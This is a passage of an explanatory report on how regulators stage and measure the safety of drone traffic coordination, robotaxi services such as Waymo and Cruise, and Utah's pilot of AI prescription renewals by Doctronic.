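NASA tested drone coordination in a series of demonstrations that ended with flights over urban areas in Nevada and Texas in 2019. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) analysed 327 live and simulated flights from the final demonstration. It counted a conflict when two flight plans overlapped and the operators had not agreed to share the airspace. Eight pairs of plans conflicted, involving 16 simulated flights, so about 95% of flights were free of conflict.

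In 7 of the 8 pairs, both flights used the same supplier. Rios and colleagues suspect that some suppliers checked new plans against those of other companies but forgot to check them against their own customers' plans. The certification tests at the time covered only coordination between suppliers, and the researchers recommended testing each supplier's own flights too.

Another 208 pairs of plans overlapped by agreement between the operators, and NASA counted these as successes. Those drones had to stay apart by some other means, such as equipment on board, and the 95% figure does not measure how well that worked. Some suppliers had automated their consent, for example by accepting every request from a simulated aircraft. The analysis left out emergencies and runs in which the main systems had not worked normally.

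Priority flights caused more trouble. The plans of 64 ordinary flights overlapped with those of 21 flights given priority or special access to a closed area, and 15 of the 64 still overlapped when the priority flight began. NASA classed this part of the test as inconclusive, partly because operators often had less than the planned five minutes to react. In one run, the organisers closed an area with about two minutes' notice. A real drone with permission to enter flew there without updating its plan, and a simulated drone had to descend through the real drone's old reservation to land.

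The FAA's field test, which ended in April 2023, also mixed live and simulated flights at sites in New York, Virginia and Texas. It measured how often drones left their volumes, including exits planned as part of a test.

| | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Flights analysed | 105 | 255 |
| Left the volume as planned | 36 | 16 |
| Left the volume unintentionally | 5 | 34 |
| Time within which 95% of alerts arrived | 4.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
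| Slowest alert | 272 seconds | 84 seconds |

About 5% of flights in New York and 13% in Virginia and Texas left their volumes of airspace by accident. These percentages count flights, so a drone that strayed for two seconds counts the same as one that never came back. The New York figure therefore doesn't support the FAA report's suggestion that drones there could stay inside their volumes 95% of the time. In Virginia and Texas, the usual causes were drones crossing the boundaries of their volumes, flights overrunning their end times and failures of the suppliers' software. Larger volumes would have helped with the first two causes but not with the software failures.

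The ASTM standard requires suppliers to send alerts within 5 seconds. The New York suppliers met this limit for 95% of alerts, while those in Virginia and Texas did not. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers about 110 metres in 7.3 seconds, more than the full width of the corridor in the example. The FAA says the slowest alerts may reflect faulty data collection rather than real delays.

Changing a plan in the air was harder still, and some suppliers' software required the drone to land first. At the Virginia and Texas sites, operators took 162 seconds on average to replan around a priority flight and 12 minutes in the worst case, though they had to do so for only seven flights.

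### Regular deliveries around Dallas

For the next stage, the FAA chose real delivery flights around Dallas and Fort Worth in North Texas. The FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation Operator Consortium Listening Session* (2023), a set of slides on traffic management for unmanned aircraft (UTM), describes the plan. The main aim was to confirm that suppliers could manage the risk of collisions between drones "safely, efficiently, and at scale". At least two suppliers had to take part, each with at least one operator. The slides set no numerical threshold for failure, either for collisions or for drones leaving their assigned volumes of airspace, and they leave the choice of useful measures to the evaluation.

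The FAA also simplified the initial system. According to a later set of FAA slides, *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* (2023), all flights would have the same priority, which avoided the problems in NASA's test. Suppliers would track how well each operator's flights stayed inside their volumes over time, but would not at first send live alerts about individual drones, so an operator might not learn of a stray drone until after the flight.

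Two delivery companies, Flytrex and Wing, began coordinating their flights there in May 2025. On 25 June 2026 they published results for January and February, which Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) reproduces. They had made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around the towns of Little Elm and Wylie, and both flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The companies reported that the system had "successfully deconflicted 100% of all operational intents, with zero airspace conflicts".

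These are the companies' own figures. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, attributes them to Flytrex. Neither article defines a conflict or cites an FAA check of the count. If the companies used the standard's meaning, they found no overlapping plans, which the software should guarantee because it checks for overlaps before take-off. The result is still useful evidence that two competitors can exchange plans automatically in regular commercial service.

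The evidence about collisions is much more limited. The articles do not report how often drones left their volumes, how close they came to each other, or how many plans the companies had to change. If the drones' routes rarely crossed at the same time, they would probably have stayed apart without any coordination.

Even if "conflict" meant a collision, zero conflicts in 8,000 flights would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 2,700, by the 3/T rule. At that upper limit, a million deliveries a year would result in about 375 collisions. The relevant exposure is also smaller than 8,000 flights, because drones can collide with each other only when they fly near each other. Daily flights more than tripled between January and February, and if both companies grew equally, the possible pairings between their drones grew about tenfold. The later weeks are therefore a better guide to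 a busy service than the two-month total.

### Hazards outside the reservation system

A supplier can route drones only around flights and obstacles that someone has entered into the system. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Reserving airspace free of other drones would not have prevented the collisions. Suppliers can also share *constraints*, which mark airspace to avoid, but someone would have had to enter the crane and keep its height and position up to date. Drones therefore still need to detect obstacles themselves.

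Buildings can also make it harder to monitor volumes reliably. *Shielded UAS Operations* (Askelson and Haritos, 2024) covers the ASSURE tests in which satellite positioning became much worse near obstacles. A drone with a wrong position estimate can leave its volume while reporting that it is still inside. The supplier would then have no reason to send an alert, and the flight would be recorded as a success.

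Most crewed aircraft do not take part in the reservation system either. In its slides for the Texas evaluation, the FAA lists nearby heliports, air ambulances and low-flying pipeline inspections, and warns operators not to assume that existing pipeline flights will participate. Only the distance between drones and crewed aircraft protects these flights, and that distance can be maintained only if the drone detects the aircraft or the pilot sees the drone.

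### The right-of-way dispute

The FAA has so far approved flights beyond the operator's sight case by case. Its proposed rule, *Part 108*, would make them routine for operators who meet a common set of requirements. According to an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported by Unmanned Airspace, the most disputed part would give drones a presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft, with several exceptions. DroneXL (2026) describes this as a reversal of a basic rule of the air.

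The proposal makes practical sense for drone companies. A drone can avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position by using a small radio receiver, but it needs radar, cameras or microphones to detect one that doesn't, and these add weight and cost. Giving drones priority over aircraft that don't broadcast would give the owners of those aircraft a reason to install a transmitter. That would shift part of the cost of detection from delivery companies to people who already fly at these heights, including owners of simple light aircraft.

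Crewed-aviation groups object that pilots cannot give way to drones they cannot see. ASSURE's researchers expect the drone to do the work of two pilots for the same reason. In the example with 1,000 encounters, a drone that stopped avoiding aircraft without transmitters would have up to 20 near misses instead of 6. The groups' objection is the stronger safety argument as long as such aircraft fly where drones deliver. The FAA partly accepts it in its proposal, which would still require drones in higher-risk areas to detect and avoid these aircraft. The two sides therefore also disagree about where that requirement should apply.

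*Part 108* (Huber, 2025) reports that the public comment period ended in October 2025 with nearly 3,100 comments. According to AirData, a drone-software company, the FAA invited further comments from 28 January to 11 February 2026 on right of way and on equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible. When this second period began, the FAA was about to miss the 1 February deadline set by presidential order for the final rule.

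Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026, one of the last steps before publication. The rule was still under review in August, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA had not published the final text when it sent the rule for review, so pilots and drone companies could not yet see whether the final text kept the right-of-way provision.

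## Robotaxis on public roads

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. Robotaxis meet far more kinds of situations on city streets than drones do in low-altitude airspace, so no single calculation like the one behind the drone's 2,000 feet can set a robotaxi's limits. Developers instead simulate many separate situations, and regulators rely heavily on what happens as a service grows.

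### The limits on a robotaxi service

A self-driving car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it may operate, including the area, types of road, speed, weather and hours. A regulator can also limit the size of the fleet or require a safety driver, a trained person behind the wheel who can take over. In California, a company describes its own domain and certifies that its cars can drive safely within it, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). The state can revoke the permit of a company that operates outside its approved domain.

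These limits reduce harm in different ways. A smaller fleet drives fewer miles, and a service that runs only in the evening avoids the busiest traffic. A speed limit mainly makes crashes less severe, because a car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Different types of road present different problems. Freeways have few pedestrians, but they have closed lanes, roadworks and police cars that deliberately slow the traffic. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence that a car will drive safely on freeways.

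### How Waymo predicts safety before a release

Waymo decides separately whether each new version of its software is ready. It describes a set of approval guidelines that a version must meet, and a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. It treats its crash statistics as a later check on this process. Its safety page doesn't list the numerical thresholds a release has to meet, so outsiders can't compare the predicted effect with the measured one the way they could for a drone's near misses.

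Simulation supplies part of the evidence. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) mentions two kinds of study, fatal-crash reconstruction and collision-avoidance testing. In a reconstruction, engineers simulate a real fatal crash with the software in place of one of the drivers and see whether the crash still happens. In a collision-avoidance test, they simulate a dangerous move by another road user and compare the software's performance with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. This is a stricter benchmark than average drivers, who are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone.

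A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead, a driver who takes one second to react covers another 11 metres before braking and stops with about 2 metres to spare. A distracted driver who takes two seconds hits the pedestrian before braking, while software that reacts in half a second stops after about 14.5 metres. At 40 mph the braking distance alone is nearly 23 metres, so even an instant reaction would not prevent the collision. Engineers can repeat such a test at different speeds to see which speed limits leave the software enough room to stop.

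As with the drone simulations, the results hold only for situations like those the engineers include. A library of human crashes covers the mistakes people make, but software can fail in ways that few people would, such as stopping in front of a fire engine and staying there. Engineers may not think to test for such a failure until it has happened on a street.

### California's permit stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and deployment, which means commercial use. In June 2025, 30 companies had permits for the first stage, 6 for the second and 3 for the third. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC has four permit levels, based on whether rides are free or paid and whether a safety driver is present.

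Until 2026, the California DMV set no minimum standard of safety performance for any of its stages. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April. Makers of ordinary cars must now submit a safety case and complete 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing stages, for a total of 100,000 miles before driverless commercial service. Makers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each stage. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the first 50,000-mile condition applies to most manufacturers, not all.

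Fifty thousand miles is very little driving for a safety test. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's estimate, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A robotaxi as safe as those drivers would have an 83% chance of finishing a 50,000-mile stage without an injury crash, and one five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. The requirement can expose frequent faults and keep out a company with almost no experience. For stronger evidence of safety, the DMV has to rely on the safety case, much as conservative Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with a short pilot.

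The DMV can revoke a permit if a company's vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define the term, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV's new power to restrict one company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions without withdrawing its whole permit may be more useful in practice. The new rules also require companies to report miles travelled, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck.

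### Tesla, Nuro and Zoox

Other companies are loosening their limits in different orders. Tesla has removed the human monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, began driverless testing in November 2026. Amazon's Zoox is working under a federal cap of 2,500 vehicles over two years.

Tesla's step is the hardest to evaluate from outside. As in any supervised pilot, the earlier record reflects the monitors as well as the software. To see what changed, an analyst would need crash and mileage data from after the monitors left. Companies must report crashes, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo shares its mileage. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Tesla's newer vehicle, the Cybercab, came under federal investigation one day after its launch in Austin.

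Nuro's move corresponds to the middle stage in California, where a company may carry passengers in driverless tests but may not charge them. Putting this stage before paid service lets a regulator examine driverless results before the company has a business that depends on continuing.

A vehicle built without a steering wheel needs a federal exemption from the usual vehicle standards, and SFCTA points out that such exemptions do not regulate the driving software. Zoox's cap of 2,500 vehicles limits how many people a fault can reach, but that is a large number for a pilot. If each vehicle drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 91 million miles a year. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 19 crashes with serious injuries over that distance. Unless someone also sets conditions for growth within the cap, a company could reach it before anyone had compared its early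 results with a tolerated level.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

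| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 13 | 287 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
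| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

Waymo reported the reductions, and some of the counts are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The intervals here apply the exact Poisson method to the Waymo counts and treat the human figures as certain, so they account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Chance is still not a plausible explanation for differences this large.

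Waymo builds the human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. It uses passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

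Drivers do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers in the "any reported injury" category. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the conclusion would be the same. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

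The 95% reduction in serious crashes is the most impressive figure but also the least certain. It is based on only three confirmed crashes, and two more would lower it to about 91%. A crash counts as serious only if Waymo can obtain a police report that describes someone as incapacitated or killed, and cases without a report are marked "unknown". Waymo's claim, quoted by Axios, to be "more than 10 times safer" than the average driver fits the serious crashes but not injury crashes in general, where the ratio is between five and six.

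About half of the injury crashes (88 of 183) were rear-end collisions, which showed the smallest reduction, at 48%. A robotaxi has less ability to prevent a crash when a driver approaches too fast from behind, but it may also brake in ways that drivers behind it do not expect. Total counts can't separate these two causes.

Waymo's own staff produced this comparison, and the company has an interest in the result. Its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the last paper Waymo cites covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation.

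### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that were not on public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They read the written account of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

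The Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer crashes (a ratio of 0.32, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40). Injury crashes were 81% less common. The Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the Waymo cars only 40% less often, and the interval for the 40% figure includes no difference.

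The crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes, too few to conclude much about safety there.

Waymo does better than human drivers in both studies, but the human benchmarks sometimes differ widely. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and weights the figure towards the dense streets where its taxis drive. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area without a correction. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes as injury crashes, so combining one study's Waymo rate with the other's human rate would be wrong. The fivefold gap still shows that a precise percentage for one city depends heavily on the human benchmark chosen.

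The injury figures are harder to interpret because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which left fewer people to hurt. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. Having fewer injuries is a benefit if an empty trip replaces one with a person aboard, but much less of one if the empty trip is extra traffic.

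IIHS mainly criticizes the data. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since shut down, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes, but its crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage. The reports are also inconsistent. Several companies may file separate reports on one crash, some accounts are entirely blacked out, and the injury scale doesn't match the one police use. In June 2025 the federal government raised the damage threshold for reporting, so a later fall in the number of reports may not mean fewer crashes.

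Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because researchers cannot keep reading every account as fleets grow. They want companies to report miles by month, city and whether a person was supervising, and the government to mark one main record for each crash. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo replied that it supported stronger reporting requirements. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress, Axios reports.

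Mileage also matters for judging news reports of crashes. The Los Angeles Times reported that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while the crash rate per million miles fell.

### San Francisco in 2023

Regulators quickly loosened the limits on robotaxis in San Francisco. Cruise received a permit for driverless testing in parts of the city in 2020. By 2022 both Cruise and Waymo could operate without a driver throughout the city, and in 2023 both got permission to charge passengers at any hour.

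The companies reported crashes to the federal government. During testing they also told the DMV how many miles they drove and how often the software handed over control. Once a company had a deployment permit, the DMV required no regular data from it. SFCTA reports that before January 2025 no California regulator collected data on incidents without a crash, apart from those handovers.

Robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency crews. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine may harm someone in a burning building several streets away, even if the car is never in a collision. In crash data, that trip looks the same as an uneventful one. The pilot therefore had no measurement of this harm to compare with any acceptable limit, although the city's agencies knew about the problem and objected to further expansion.

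On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, dragged her about 20 feet and pinned her until rescuers arrived. A human driver would probably have stopped after such an impact. A crash database records this as one crash with a serious injury, and neither that category nor an average crash rate shows that the car kept moving with a person underneath it. Teoh and colleagues found two serious-injury crashes among Cruise's 41, but the way one of them happened was more alarming than the number.

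California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment in the same month (SFCTA describes the permits as revoked). The area where Cruise could run driverless cars went from the whole city to nothing within weeks of a single crash. Regulators responded far more slowly to the obstruction problem. The CPUC began requiring data on stopped vehicles and blocked roads in January 2025, though companies have had much of it redacted as confidential. The DMV's rules of April 2026 then let local emergency officials close an area to robotaxis electronically. Companies must direct their cars out within two minutes and answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

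Suspending Cruise after the crash was defensible, because nobody could be sure the next car would stop. But a regulator that can only approve or suspend tends to tolerate moderate problems and then react very strongly to a shocking one. The DMV's new power to impose narrower restrictions could make it easier to intervene earlier.

### School buses and freeway roadworks

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several of its cars drove past buses displaying these signals, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update and does not by itself restrict where or when the cars may drive.

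The pilot measured crashes, but illegally passing a stopped bus seldom causes one, so Waymo's crash comparison cannot show whether its cars stop for buses. The pilot needed to record how many stopped buses the cars met and what share they passed illegally. The same figures would be the right test of the repair, since a recall shows only that the software changed. If the cars had been illegally passing one stopped bus in 200, then by the 3/T rule, about 600 encounters without a violation would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. A large fleet could meet that many buses quickly, but the company would have to log every encounter, because complaints from bus drivers do not show how many buses the cars met.

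In March 2024, the CPUC allowed Waymo to drive at up to 65 mph, on freeways as well as local roads. Waymo said at the time that it had "no immediate plans" to take passengers onto freeways, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. It waited until November 2025 to do so, which was more cautious than its permit required.

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times in spring 2026, Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It returned to freeways in July and expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

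On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. It said the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures. Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too, while its service on surface streets continued.

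Waymo stressed that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, which also meant that they did not count in its main safety measure. The DMV called the driving an "imminent hazard" because people were working in those zones, and it was right to act before one of them was hit. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, so its 95% reduction in serious crashes was not evidence that the cars could handle them.

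The limit changed within a week in November, whereas dealing with blocked fire engines took years. The change also applied only to the type of road that had caused the trouble. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

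Loosening the limit again will be harder. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the DMV's condition that Waymo must show "effective corrective actions", which sets no numerical threshold. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel, but they will presumably stop a car before it enters a work zone, so the tests would not show whether the fix works. A sensible stage gate would specify how many work zones, across different layouts, the cars must handle without help before passengers return.

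### San Francisco's proposal for measurable stages

SFCTA's September 2025 proposal would replace broad approvals with five stages, each with its own limits and conditions.

| | Testing with driver | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per 250,000 residents | 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Top speed (mph) | 65 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
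| Hours | Any | Evening | Evening | Midday and evening | Any |
| Earlier miles required | None | 2 million with a safety driver | 1 million driverless | 2 million driverless | 5 million driverless |
| Obstructions of emergency crews per 100 million miles | 0 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

The first mileage requirement is 40 times the DMV's. At every stage, a company would also have to stay below 132 property-damage collisions, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. SFCTA took these figures from national data and calls them placeholders. Other thresholds cover cars that stop in traffic for more than 2 or 15 minutes and cars that someone has to retrieve. If a company failed to meet a threshold, the regulator could put it on provisional status or return it to an earlier stage, but would be free to consider the circumstances.

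The authority tested the scheme on an invented company called Omicron. In its first three months without drivers, Omicron covered about 309,000 miles and had one minor collision. That is a rate of 324 collisions per 100 million miles, so it failed. It moved to provisional status, drove more miles without another collision and passed, with its rate down to 77 by the end of the stage.

Whether a company passes after 309,000 miles is mostly luck. A company whose true collision rate was exactly at the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one collision over that distance, which would make it fail. Otherwise it would have a perfect record. Omicron later recovered by driving more miles, which did not require its software to improve. The death threshold works even less well in the early stages, because one death would fail any company and a record without deaths would prove nothing.

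SFCTA says its scheme is mainly meant to limit the public's exposure to danger, and that statistical proof of safety is a separate task. Given that aim, a pause after one collision can make sense. But the regulator should then use the pause to investigate that collision, and should not treat the collision as a measure of how safe the company is.

Waymo's record also shows how much the placeholders matter. In Los Angeles, it had 86 injury crashes per 100 million miles, each of which hurt at least one person. It would have failed the limit of 75 injuries, even though its rate was 65% below Waymo's estimate for human drivers there. For property damage, the result depends on what counts as a crash. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes of all kinds in about 50 million miles, or 744 per 100 million. Only 43 of them were injury-free crashes that someone might have reported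 to the police, which is about 86 per 100 million and well within the limit of 132. A workable scheme therefore needs local human rates, as SFCTA acknowledges, and the same definition of a crash for people and robotaxis.

The strongest part of the proposal is its direct count of blocked emergency crews and stranded cars. With those figures, regulators could have spotted San Francisco's problem in 2023 before they approved the expansion. The proposal would still have missed some problems. Its metrics don't include illegal passes of school buses or entries into closed work zones, and Waymo had driven far more than 5 million miles before it took passengers onto freeways. Each new type of road needs its own conditions, and the list of metrics has to grow when a pilot reveals a new kind of failure.

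### Does slow staging cost lives?

The opposing argument is that restricting robotaxis can also hurt people. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, every trip that a permit rule leaves to a human driver carries an avoidable risk. The people who would be hurt on those trips are hard to identify, so regulators hear much less about them than about people injured by robotaxis.

Waymo's figures strongly support this argument. Its cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had in 271 million miles, or one fewer for every 5 million miles. At that rate, if a rule delayed a service for a year and the service would have replaced 100 million miles of human driving in that time, there would be about 20 more serious crashes. The delay can be long. Omicron started testing in January 2022 and did not reach the final stage until 2027.

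The evidence is weaker for deaths than for injuries. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's count of three confirmed crashes covers serious injuries as well as deaths, so at most three were fatal. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to test the death rate, but their figure applies only if nobody dies. Cars with so few serious crashes probably also prevent deaths, but the mileage is not yet enough to prove it.

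The argument also assumes that robotaxi trips replace human driving. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce the benefit or reverse it. The argument applies only to companies whose cars are safer than human drivers, and Waymo's record is not evidence about Tesla, Nuro or Zoox. Suppose a new company's cars will either match Waymo's or have serious crashes three times as often as human drivers. Each million miles would prevent 0.2 serious crashes in the first case and add 0.42 in the second. Expansion would be worth the risk only if the chance of matching Waymo were above about 68%.

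A fairly short pilot can show whether cars are much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers by counting common injuries. Over a million miles, cars with Waymo's record would have about 0.7 injury crashes, human drivers nearly 4, and cars three times as dangerous as human drivers about 11. Omicron took a year to drive that far in its pilot stage with around 150 vehicles, and a larger fleet would need less time. Waiting for this information does little harm compared with releasing a dangerous fleet across a city. Once a company has it, holding the same cars to 25 mph in the evening for several more years is much harder to justify.

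Moving too fast can also cause delay. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Teoh and colleagues note that this death and the Cruise collision were each enough to end a company's programme. The freeway ban did much less harm to Waymo's programme because the DMV restricted only the roads where its cars had failed. If a company has a strong record, a regulator can quickly loosen limits on fleet size and hours on city streets while still requiring separate evidence before the cars drive on freeways or in snow.

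## AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. It was the first US state to allow this. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a video-visit service. A wrongly renewed drug may harm a patient months later, and nobody may connect the two, whereas a robotaxi's mistake often shows up at once as a crash or a blocked road. The pilot has therefore mostly measured how often physicians agree with the system's decisions, which is easier to count.

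### A regulatory sandbox for medicine

State and federal law do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah allowed the pilot through a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator suspends particular rules for a company for a limited time and under agreed conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state will not enforce certain licensing and conduct rules against Doctronic if the company follows the agreement. Patients can still sue, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

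Utah cannot waive federal law, which remains in force under the agreement. But the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A sandbox lets a state collect data before it writes permanent rules, but the office judging the pilot may want it to succeed. The Next Web (2026) objects that the AI office is supposed to encourage AI adoption, and that a commerce department has different incentives from a patient-safety regulator. The department says its only interest is finding the best policy. Yet it celebrated the partnership in a press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), before the pilot had published any data. How Utah judges this pilot will also matter for others,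 since the office has about 40 new proposals to evaluate.

### How a request is handled

The operating limit is a list of permitted drugs and a set of rules for passing cases to a physician. The list has about 190 common drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

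1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system reads the label and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.
3. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
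4. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician, for example because the answers conflict or suggest a complication.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. When a reporter tried the service for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), it refused a normally eligible renewal and referred the reporter to a video consultation. The reporter had refilled the drug recently, so the referral may well have been right.

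Pharmacists see a label identifying the renewal as coming from an AI system, and they can send any case to a Doctronic physician. Some have told the state that the service is convenient when a prescription needs reauthorising. The patient's own doctor has a smaller role, because referrals go to Doctronic's physicians. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A patient whose prescription is correctly renewed could therefore still miss a blood-pressure reading or a cancer screening.

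### Is it 250 patients or 250 per drug class?

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases, with less physician review in each.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has made it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across all drugs in the first phase, but several news reports describe a count by drug class. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, says that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, and Fortune (2026) gives a similar account. The agreement takes precedence over these reports. The AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, but the state's later descriptions do not mention a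 count by class.

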